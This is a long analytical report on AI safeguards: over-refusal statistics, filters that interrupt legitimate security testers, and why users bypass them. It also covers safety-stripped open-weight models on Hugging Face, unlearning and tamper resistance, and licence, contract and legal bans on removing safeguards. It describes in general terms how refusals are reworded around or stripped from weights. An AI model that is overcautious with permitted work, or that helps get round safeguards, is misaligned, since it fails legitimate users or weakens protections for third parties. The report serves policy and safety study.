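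Over-refusal hasn't fallen steadily from one model to the next. In cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Fable 5.1 gave fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but its filters were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Anthropic had chosen a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking. If other developers reason the same way, the most capable models will often interrupt legitimate specialists the most.

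These tests measured how often safeguards interrupted people, but not what the people did next. Some evidence on that comes from factories, where workers sometimes disable machine guards, such as a door that stops the machine when someone opens it. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey of this practice in metalworking companies by Germany's accident insurers. The 940 respondents, most of them inspectors or safety specialists, estimated that workers had disabled almost 37% of protective devices, permanently or temporarily. The companies' own safety specialists estimated just under a third.

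A press notice from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, gives the figure as 37% of machines, but the survey question was about devices. About 43% of the reasons respondents gave concerned time, such as working faster or meeting a production target. In a separate study of about 200 machines with defeated guards, 58% dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the main cause.

The insurers repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022, this time across all industries. In DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, 839 respondents estimated on average that workers had defeated guards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where the guard was permanently out of action. The drop from 37% doesn't prove an improvement, because the earlier figure counts devices in one industry and the later one counts machines in many, though more than half of respondents thought tampering had become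 less common over the previous decade. Both surveys collected estimates, not inspection results. People found the second survey through trade fairs, magazines and social media, so those already worried about tampering may have been more likely to answer. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from defeated guards.

The later survey also asked which tasks led people to defeat guards. Finding and fixing faults came first, at 63%, followed by setup and repair, each at just over half. All three usually require someone to watch the machine move at close range. If the manufacturer provides no safe way to do that, the worker has a reason to disable the guard. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) likewise attributes most tampering to guards that don't fit the way people use the machine. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) recommends removing the incentive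 to tamper by paying more attention to users' needs.

For AI, this is an argument for authorised exceptions. Much like a safe set-up mode for a mechanic, a vetted access programme lets a security tester work while some protection stays in place. Without one, a tester may reword a refused but legitimate request until it gets through, or switch to a model with weaker safeguards. A developer whose coding agent requires approval for every trivial command has a similar reason to turn off all the approval prompts, including the one that might have prevented a disaster.

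The comparison has limits. A machine guard mainly protects the person using the machine and colleagues nearby, so its designers can assume that users don't want an accident. An AI filter also has to stop people who want to cause harm, and changes that make it less annoying for other users may help these people too. A mechanic who defeats a guard also risks their own fingers, while most AI users don't have a similar reason to leave a filter alone.

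Managers as well as designers can affect whether people bypass safeguards. Half of the respondents in the later German survey knew of a case in which a supervisor was aware of the tampering. Where supervisors had tolerated it, respondents put the share of machines with defeated guards at 33%, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and about twice as many reported a resulting accident. The survey can't show that tolerance caused the difference, since a company with badly designed machines might have more tampering and more tolerance of it. Otto's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2022) nevertheless concludes that supervisors are the best protection until every workplace has guards that are tamper-proof and easy to use. In a software company, that supervisor may be an administrator who knows that developers skip the approval prompts and has to decide whether to lock the setting.

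## What is left of the restriction when anyone can download the model?

A security tester who wants fewer refusals from Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra has to ask the company that runs it. People who download an open-weight model can cheaply remove its trained refusals without asking anyone, and the developer will usually never know. The developer still controls what it teaches the model before release and whether it releases the weights at all. After release, hosting sites can make the altered copies harder to find and licence terms can forbid some uses, but neither can change a file on someone's own computer.

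### Thousands of stripped models, and more copies

The AI security company 10a Labs tried to count safety-stripped models for *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), published in September. Its researchers searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for uploads made between January 2024 and early March 2026. They used 55 search terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything 15 prolific producers had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories, which are pages that each hold a model or a dataset, and used OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to sort them.

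GPT-5 classified about 30% of the repositories as false alarms. It classified 3,471 as original safety-stripped models and 8,164 as repackaged copies, most of which other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. The remaining 725 were blends of several models, or datasets that it classified as malicious. Producers made about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when new software automated much of the work. Over the next four and a half months, they made about 338 a month.

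The people who remove refusals from models are mostly different from those who repackage the results. At least 1,055 accounts had produced a model with its refusals removed. Most had produced only one, and about a quarter also repackaged models. Repackaging is much more concentrated, and three accounts made 52% of the copies. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals.

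If Hugging Face deletes an original model, an average of 2.4 copies remain, under other accounts and sometimes on other sites. Each copy works without the original, and anyone who has downloaded one can upload it again. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that this happened on a large scale in 2025, after Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models depicting real people under pressure from payment processors. Civitai's users organised to save the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face.

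Acting against the busiest repackagers would affect more of the supply than deleting originals. One of the three accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face since the study, along with its 936 copies. According to 10a Labs, other copies of those models still circulate, though it does not say how many. Someone else could probably take over the work, since much of it is automated.

The researchers also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend a stripped model. They classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that the developers built them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. They called the other 75% "ambiguous" because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of all the applications, followed by security tools and programs for processing documents, at 16% each.

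The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, before the surge in stripped models and at about the time such models became easier to install. 10a Labs concludes that convenience matters more than supply. The coincidence in timing is weak evidence for this, but if the conclusion is right, a host could reduce the use of stripped models by making them less convenient to get, even though it can't eliminate them.

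All of these numbers are uncertain. Nobody checked a sample of GPT-5's classifications, and 10a Labs did not measure how many stripped models it missed or how many ordinary ones it counted by mistake. The study covers public pages on two sites, so it leaves out private collections and Chinese hosting sites. It also counts repositories, several of which may hold the same weights. The 25% figure is probably the least reliable, because it depends on a judgement about what an application is for.

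A model advertised as stripped of its safety layer may still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj (2025), in an earlier survey that 10a Labs cites, found that such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

### What hosts forbid and what they host

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits malicious code and "content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems", according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the copy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The policy also requires uploaders to reduce the risk that people will use their files to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. The company can remove files, suspend accounts, and act case by case against a model that breaks no specific rule.

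Yet in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, for Transformer. These models don't clearly breach the policy, because a model stripped of its refusals isn't necessarily designed for attacks, and novelists as well as criminals might want one.

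Some of the models are harder to defend. In early October Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The stripped version's name advertised it for offensive hacking. The uploader still had other models labelled "unrestricted" on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting some conditions. A different account offered a version it described as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said it had tested the model on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left others.

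The policy is vague, but even material it clearly forbids has stayed up. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models made to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, which the policy prohibits. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, also warns in *Hugging Face* of reports that users have uploaded models that can produce non-consensual and other harmful material, although the company says it removes models that break its rules.

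GitHub has a more detailed test for tools that could produce terrorist content or sexual images of people without their consent. According to its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, GitHub considers how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains, which sites it links to and what kind of support its maintainers provide. If Hugging Face judged stripped models this way, a model advertised for ransomware would probably fail. But the uploader could remove that claim and upload the same file under a blander name, so rules that depend on marketing mostly change how models are described.

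Safeguards on downloadable models may still be worth having. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Transformer that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed is different. A person acting on impulse is more likely to use a ready-made model that comes up in a search than to learn how to make one.

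People who download stripped models also put themselves at risk. In November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. Two were advertised as "uncensored" and hid a Windows program that would let an attacker control the user's computer. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all five, but a copy of one remained on another site. Very few of the scanned models were malicious, but anyone who wants a stripped model has to trust the stranger who altered it, since the original developer's signature no longer matches the file.

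### How much the refusals were doing

In July 2026, counter-terrorism researchers published the pilot results of a benchmark that measures whether AI models will help terrorists. They put harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Each request was a single question with no follow-up. Two of the models were publicly available versions with their safeguards removed.

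The stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals, and another 15% included a warning that the request was dangerous but still answered it. About a third of all answers gave more help with making a weapon or planning an attack than an ordinary web search would.

The refusals therefore had some effect, though less than their developers would have hoped. The size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers tested only two stripped models, and the overall figures mix models of very different sizes and makers. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the researchers' list. Open weights did not in themselves make a model less safe in these tests. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest, alongside Anthropic's Claude. However, a stranger can modify Falcon3 to refuse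 nothing, while anyone outside Anthropic would have to steal Claude's weights to do the same.

A model that agrees to a harmful request is dangerous only if it is also good at the task. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and found that it could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. A model that always complies but succeeds only about one time in eight is a limited danger to any one target, but an attacker can run it many times. Removing refusals can also weaken a model's other abilities.

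Evidence of actual harm is patchy, because a model on a private computer leaves no logs for its developer to inspect. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* found mostly anecdotes. In a chat room supporting the Islamic State group, for example, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. The evidence is firmer for images, as Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

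### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer that expects people to remove its model's refusals has to consider what the model could do without them. One response is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model lacks the knowledge to help with dangerous requests even if it no longer refuses them.

Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills. Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts for comparison. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

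| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The released version can still solve more than twice as many of the tasks as its predecessor, probably because finding and exploiting a flaw draws on the same skills as writing and repairing software, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Bengio and colleagues also treat strong coding ability as the standard example of a skill that is valuable to customers and useful to attackers.

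Moonshot had set itself the narrower goal of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" among open-weight models. By its own figures it succeeded, since DeepSeek's model scored higher. The rule is reasonable for one company, because withholding a skill that people can already download elsewhere protects nobody. But it limits how dangerous downloadable models become only if every developer follows it. Once one developer publishes a more dangerous model, the others can match it without breaking the rule.

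Filtering seems to work better for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained without text on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models protected by methods applied after initial training. Someone with enough material and computing power could still teach it the subject, just as Stable Diffusion's users could retrain it to produce nude images. That takes more work than removing refusals, because the person has to supply the missing knowledge.

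### Safeguards that resist tampering

Developers would prefer a model that keeps both its knowledge and its refusals no matter how anyone changes the weights. Researchers call this property tamper resistance, and no open-weight developer had convincingly demonstrated it by mid-2026.

The most studied approach is unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to suppress knowledge it already has. Bengio and colleagues found in late 2025 that relatively little further training could reverse it, and described the protections for open-weight models in general as "immature". In 2026, independent teams attacked the best unlearning methods and undid the protection with several hundred steps of further training, which is very few by the field's standards. Filtering the training data remained the hardest safeguard to remove, but researchers don't yet know which abilities it works for beyond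 a few areas such as biology.

Unlearning may still deter a casual user, but a developer would be unwise to publish a highly dangerous model on the assumption that unlearning will hold.

### Testing the model as if its safeguards were gone

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight models in 2025, it trained a version of the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking, according to the gpt-oss model card. The company used its own advanced training methods, but the altered version still did not reach the "High" capability level at which OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model came close to matching it.

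OpenAI's test is better evidence about a downloadable model than a high refusal rate, because it doesn't depend on the refusals surviving. But it is still a forecast, because OpenAI tested the methods it knew in 2025, and people can alter the weights for as long as copies exist, using whatever methods and equipment they have at the time. OpenAI also decided for itself what level of danger was acceptable.

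Such tests remain uncommon. The counter-terrorism researchers want every developer of a powerful open-weight model to try removing its safeguards before release and publish the results. They knew of no developer that had done this for a major release, although OpenAI's test comes close.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking skills against those of other models. They switched off the safeguards around the closed American models. K3 still had its safeguards, but these did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3 was limited by its ability instead. In 41 tasks, it never managed to run its own code through flaws in the engine that Chrome uses for web programs, while the most capable models in the comparison managed it in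 20 on average.

### Releasing in stages, or not at all

Moonshot offered K3 on its own servers from 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. The governments' evaluation came out on 23 July, which left four days to consider it before the weights were released. Moonshot left a similar gap of under two weeks with K3.1 Pro. During that time, the developer can still correct a fault or cancel the release of the weights.

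A gap this short is useful mainly for catching obvious problems. Outsiders are also limited in what they can check, because they can use the running service but don't have the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that until the weights appear, "open-weight" describes an intention and nobody outside the company can verify its figures. By 11 November, a week after the date Moonshot had set for publishing the weights, an uploader on Hugging Face was advertising an "unrestricted" K3.1 Pro.

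K3.1 Pro is too large to run on a home computer, which gives some protection. About 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs counted held much smaller models of three to eight billion parameters, which can run on a good laptop. But a business with enough hardware could run a stripped version of a large model and sell access to it. At least one commercial service already sells access to smaller stripped models, including one it commissioned.

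Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose a system of tiers in which developers open a model further only after showing that they can manage the risks. Developers would restrict or withhold a model that poses a credible threat of misuse. This order is sensible because publishing weights is irreversible, but there is no common standard for what counts as safe enough. Özcan and colleagues note that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another releases a similar one after little testing.

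Withholding weights therefore gives defenders time to prepare. Estimates in 2026 put open-weight models three to twelve months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Software companies can use the stronger models during those months to find and fix flaws in their software, before attackers get comparable models without safeguards. A few months help less against biological weapons, because those defences take far longer to build.

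### The case for unrestricted models

People who make and use stripped models have serious arguments, and some security experts partly agree with them. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails have legitimate uses in catching criminals and security research. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counter-terrorism research centre, added that police could use such a model to simulate a terrorist attack. Woodward also accepts that these models help professionals investigate flaws, according to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face Revealed to Be Hosting AI Models for Cyberattacks* (Ho, 2026).

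The vetted programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic now meet only part of this need. A tester whose client forbids sending code to outside servers, for example, may have good reason to prefer a local model. This justifies giving professionals capable models with fewer refusals, but it is a weaker argument for letting anyone download them.

Researchers also need to study how safeguards fail. Ho reports that the developer of one popular removal tool claims most demand for models with their safeguards removed comes from legitimate research. Nobody has the data to confirm this. 10a Labs' figures cover only public applications, and most people who run a model at home never publish one.

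The same developer sees a model as a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and sees criminal use as an unavoidable result of making tools. On this view, an adult with a computer is entitled to ask a model anything, and whoever commits a crime is to blame for it. The argument is strongest for questions that mainly concern the person asking, such as questions about their own health or research for a novel, and weaker when someone else bears the risk.

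The comparison with a search engine also understates what a model does. In the counter-terrorism pilot, many answers went beyond what a search would have found. Hunter has watched stripped models respond cheerfully to plans for a bomb, and worries more about the encouragement than about the information. Such a model could give an isolated person the approval that nobody around them would.

Distrust of the developers is harder to answer. The toolmaker complained to NPR that "there's this very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable", and called the result a stifling intellectual climate. Anthropic's hidden limit on helping rival AI developers showed that a company can restrict a model in ways that suit its own business. Users who run the weights on their own computers at least know that nobody can quietly change the model.

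The toolmaker also argues that governments and AI companies will have unrestricted models in any case, and that if nobody else does, this "will lock in power structures forever". But ordinary open-weight models already spread some of this power, because people can inspect, adapt and run them without the developer's permission. Moonshot argues that open-weight models can also improve security by letting more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. People can get both benefits from a model that refuses to help with ransomware.

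Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits of stripped models do not outweigh the risks, especially since whoever releases one loses control of it. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". Ho reports that Arditi would like researchers to look for a middle ground between a model that its developer controls completely and one with almost every limit removed.

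Arditi's suggestion addresses users' complaints better than removing every restriction does. Most users who resent a refusal object to a particular rule, perhaps on sex in fiction or frank medical advice, and don't want help making a nerve agent. A developer could let them change the contested rules while keeping the few that almost everyone accepts. Users could still remove those few from a downloaded model, but fewer people would have a reason to look for a copy without them.

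## Can licences, terms of service and laws forbid removal?

Most large AI developers forbid customers from bypassing their safeguards, and some have extended the ban to models that anyone can download. A developer can close the account of a customer who breaks this rule. To act against someone running downloaded weights at home, it would have to learn what the person did, find them and sue, without knowing whether the law protects weights. On 2 April 2026, Google and NVIDIA each introduced open-weight terms that omitted the ban. Legislators have mostly set rules for which safeguards developers must build and what they must report, and have seldom made removing safeguards an offence.

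### Terms of service

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit individual users from trying to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" on its services. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends input to its products, including through another company's cloud. It bans intentionally bypassing or interfering with guardrails, including by jailbreaking (talking a model into breaking its rules). Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits content that helps anyone circumvent "abuse protections or safety filters".

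The three companies treat exceptions differently. Anthropic's ban applies only to people without its prior authorisation, which allows it to run a vetted programme for security testers. Anthropic may also tailor its use restrictions in contracts with some governments, and it later had a dispute with the Pentagon over this. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. OpenAI's clause has no exceptions, so a researcher who bypasses ChatGPT's refusals to report the weakness breaches it unless OpenAI has separately agreed to the test.

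These clauses mostly concern bypass, because customers of a hosted service can't access the model's weights. They make the bypass itself a breach, so the developer doesn't have to prove what the user meant to do with the answer. Under Anthropic's policy, however, a blocked request is not in itself a violation. Anthropic also forbids using Claude to bypass the guardrails of other companies' services.

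The usual penalty is loss of access. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), users who circumvent safeguards may lose access or face other penalties, and OpenAI's terms allow them to appeal. OpenAI sends most disputes to private arbitration but keeps the right to ask a court to stop abuse of its services. Anthropic can warn a user or slow their access before suspending or closing the account. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to find violations, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, and may restrict a person's whole Google account for repeated violations. That threat deters someone who keeps years of email there much more than losing a chatbot would.

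Outsiders can't tell how often developers enforce these rules. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers in 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions, but found that developers rarely reveal how they enforce them. He also warned that strict enforcement can keep researchers out. A banned person can open another account, so Anthropic has a separate rule against that.

A ban can also disappear from a company's terms with little notice. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Circumventing Model Safety Features* records that in May 2026 the AWS service terms forbade customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, to "disable or circumvent any safety filters or mechanisms". The tracker lists the clause as removed on 11 July. This is weak evidence that AWS now permits circumvention, because a tracker may log a deletion when a company only moves a rule, and AWS has had a similar ban in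 its separate Responsible AI Policy. Bedrock customers who use Claude must follow Anthropic's policy regardless.

### Microsoft's lawsuit

Closing an account does little to stop people who use someone else's. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had used stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service and had sold others a way around its safeguards.

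Microsoft invoked the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which restricts breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. It also alleged trademark violations under the Lanham Act and racketeering, meaning that the group operated as a criminal enterprise. Under Virginia law, it claimed interference with its property and with its contracts.

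The court granted early orders against the group and let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had identified two more in the United States but was withholding their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

The case shows that a company with money and evidence can disrupt a business built on bypassing safeguards. But most of the claims concern stolen access and would stand even if the service had no safety filter. The early orders therefore give little guidance on whether a paying customer breaks the law by bypassing a filter from their own account. The hacking claim would not apply to someone who runs an open-weight model at home, because they don't use a stolen password or the developer's servers.

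### Licences for downloadable models

An open-weight developer can't close the account of someone who runs the model themselves, so it puts its rules in the licence. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", or to help others do so, which includes writing removal tools for them. The word "intentionally" matters because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident. Meta left the word out of an almost identical clause for an earlier model, Chameleon, so on a strict reading a user who weakened its refusals by accident could have broken that clause.

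Google did more to bind people who receive its models from someone else. Its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bans attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters" in Gemma, its family of open-weight models. The *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) require anyone who shares a Gemma model, or a modified version, to include the use restrictions as an enforceable term in their own agreement with the next user. They must also mark the files they changed. If Google ends the agreement over a breach, the user must delete every copy. Google also reserves a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", which it could conceivably do remotely for a model running on a web service but not for one on a disconnected laptop.

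The wording may not cover a refusal trained into the weights, which isn't obviously a "safety filter". A court might treat it as one, or might rely on the clause's second half, which bans intentionally making the model act against the policy. Someone who removes the refusals and then asks only harmless questions would have a reasonable defence.

NVIDIA's wording was more precise, but it changed between versions. The June 2024 Open Model License had no guardrail clause among its conditions of use (NVIDIA, 2024). By April 2025, NVIDIA had added one that automatically ended a user's rights if they bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail in the model (NVIDIA, 2025). In October, NVIDIA softened the clause so that rights ended only if the user did this "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case" (NVIDIA, 2025).

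Suppose the output filter in the earlier example, which blocks answers scoring 0.70 or above, came with an NVIDIA model. If a company raised the threshold to 0.95, both 2025 versions would cover the change, because they mention a guardrail's settings and any reduction in its effectiveness. If a hospital switched the filter off and installed a stricter one of its own, it would apparently have lost its licence under the April text but would have kept it under the October text.

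The October clause was the best of these bans because it allowed a business to replace a safeguard and penalised only those who removed one without replacing it. But it was NVIDIA's standard approach for less than six months. NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement (2026), released on 2 April 2026, has no guardrail clause, and the permission it grants is irrevocable unless the user brings certain copyright or patent lawsuits. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), a model released in August, uses OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI models.

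Google did the same on the same day, releasing Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) cites autonomy, control and clarity as reasons for the change, and says developers will no longer have to navigate "prescriptive terms of service". By then, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. Google gave up little practical control, because no legal department could have checked all those variants for missing refusals.

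The change doesn't apply to everything the two companies publish. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* keeps the ban for its medical models, and NVIDIA's Community Model License has a similar one. Older Gemma models also remain under the older terms, so stripping the refusals from Gemma 3 risks breaching them, even though Google permits users to modify Gemma 4.

### Would a court enforce the ban?

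A licence is permission to do something the law would otherwise forbid, such as copying a novel. Copyright protects original human expression, but weights are numbers that a computer calculates during training. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a 2025 case about a picture credited to a machine, a federal appeals court confirmed that US copyright requires a human author. If nobody holds copyright in a set of weights, a person who has a copy may not need a licence to alter it, and might still be able to alter it lawfully after the developer ends the licence.

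Developers can argue that people choose the training data, design the model and steer its training, and that this may be enough human creativity to earn copyright. This argument is untested, and it is weak for the individual weights, which no person chose. Copyright is more likely to cover the code and documentation that come with a model.

Developers can also rely on contract law, which doesn't depend on copyright. Google and NVIDIA both write their terms so that using the model counts as accepting them. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who downloads a copy with the refusals removed may never have seen the terms. Google tries to prevent this by requiring anyone who shares the model to pass on the restrictions, but this works only if everyone in the chain complies, including whoever removed the refusals. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contract terms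 that have the same effect as copyright.

If copyright does protect the weights, the wording of the licence matters. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over free model-railway software, a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can be copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. NVIDIA's 2025 licence sets such conditions, making its permission "explicitly conditioned" on full compliance.

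Even a valid ban needs someone willing to enforce it. The developer has the right to sue but usually has little to gain. It gave the model away, so it would struggle to show a financial loss. There are also thousands of safety-stripped models, many made by hobbyists. The victim of a fraud committed with a stripped model suffers a loss but isn't a party to the licence.

A takedown notice is cheaper than a lawsuit. Under the DMCA, a copyright holder can ask a website to remove an infringing file, and most sites comply without checking whether the copyright is valid. Meta used such notices in 2023 after the weights of its first LLaMA model leaked. But if the uploader formally objects, the developer has to sue to keep the file down. A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 mostly gives up this option too, since the licence already lets everyone modify and share the model.

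Open-source organisations object to use restrictions even where they are enforceable. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, doesn't accept licences that exclude a field of work. The Free Software Foundation's first freedom is to run a program for any purpose. One reason for objecting is that a product may contain hundreds of components, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, nobody could work out which uses of the whole product were allowed. This worry seems realistic given Klyman's 127 restrictions. Another reason is that such clauses make a private company the judge of acceptable behaviour, while criminals will ignore the licence anyway.

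Supporters of Responsible AI Licenses, a family of licences that list forbidden uses, reply that developers can share standard clauses. Klyman found some movement in that direction, with more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face using the Llama 2 licence. Supporters also argue that a clause can influence law-abiding companies even if it never stops a criminal. This second reply is better, because a bank's lawyers read licences. NVIDIA's October clause would have given them a reason to ask what had replaced a missing filter, even though it would have given an anonymous uploader no reason to ask.

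### California's 96-hour rule

California has tried to address disabled safeguards with a narrow law, the AI Transparency Act. It requires generators of images, video and audio, but not text, to put a hidden label in their output. The label, called a latent disclosure, gives the company and system that made the content, the date and a unique identifier.

The original version of the California AI Transparency Act covered systems with more than a million monthly users. According to the text reproduced in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, a company that licensed such a system had to require the licensee by contract to keep the labelling function. If the company found out that a licensee had disabled the function, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the rule took effect on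 2 August 2026, after a delay from January.

SB 1000 replaced it on 30 September, less than two months after it took effect. The new law applied immediately and also removed the million-user threshold. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new procedure. The provider now has 72 hours either to end the licensee's authorisation or to notify the licensee that it is breaking the law. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to restore the labels or stop using the system, and must report back. If it doesn't report, or reports that it has done neither, the provider must tell the state's attorney general.

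Suppose an image company licenses its generator to a greeting-card app and learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December 2026 that the app's engineers have disabled the labels.

| Time | Under the old rule | Under the rule now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 10 December, 9 a.m. | No deadline | Last moment for the company to end the authorisation or send a notice |
| Friday 11 December, 9 a.m. | Last moment to revoke the licence, after which the app must stop using the generator | No deadline |
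| Monday 14 December, 9 a.m. | No deadline | If the notice went out on Thursday at 9 a.m., last moment for the app to restore the labels or stop |

The app could therefore keep producing unlabelled pictures for a week instead of four days, but its makers would also get a chance to fix the fault and stay in business. That is sensible if the fault was a mistake. The new procedure also removes a conflict with irrevocable licences. Under the old rule, a developer that had released an image generator under Apache 2.0 might have had to revoke a licence it had promised never to revoke, whereas now it can send a notice.

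The weak point is that the company's duty begins only when it knows what an identifiable licensee has done, and it has no duty to look. *SB 1000* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June draft, presents both limits as clarifications. They are understandable, since nobody could check every computer running an open-weight generator, but they give companies a reason not to look. The act's original penalty was also modest for a large company, at $5,000 for each day of a violation.

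From 1 January 2027, California will prohibit sites that make generative AI systems available from knowingly offering ones that fail its labelling requirement, according to Morgan Lewis. This could affect modified image generators on a site such as Hugging Face, but a model whose refusals had been removed would still comply if it continued to label its output.

Another law signed on 30 September comes closer to banning removal itself. It prohibits "the deletion of a digital watermark", according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). A watermark helps people recognise an AI-made image, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making a harmful one.

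### The EU AI Act and people who modify systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people for credit. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them.

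Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a provider must design a high-risk system so that a person can oversee it, disregard its output and stop it. Article 15 requires the system to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to change its use, output or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Depending on the system, this may include protection against tampering with its training data or inputs. Both articles place duties on the provider, and neither penalises an outsider who defeats the safeguards.

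Under Article 25, someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The Act defines this as a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Someone who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one also becomes its provider.

For example, an employer might buy software that ranks job applicants and requires a recruiter to confirm each rejection. If the employer disables the confirmation step to save time, and the software maker's assessment hadn't allowed for that change, the employer has probably made a substantial modification. It would then have to show that the altered software meets the Act's requirements, including the one on human oversight, which is harder to meet without the confirmation step. This gives the employer a strong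 incentive to keep the step, even without a specific ban on removing it.

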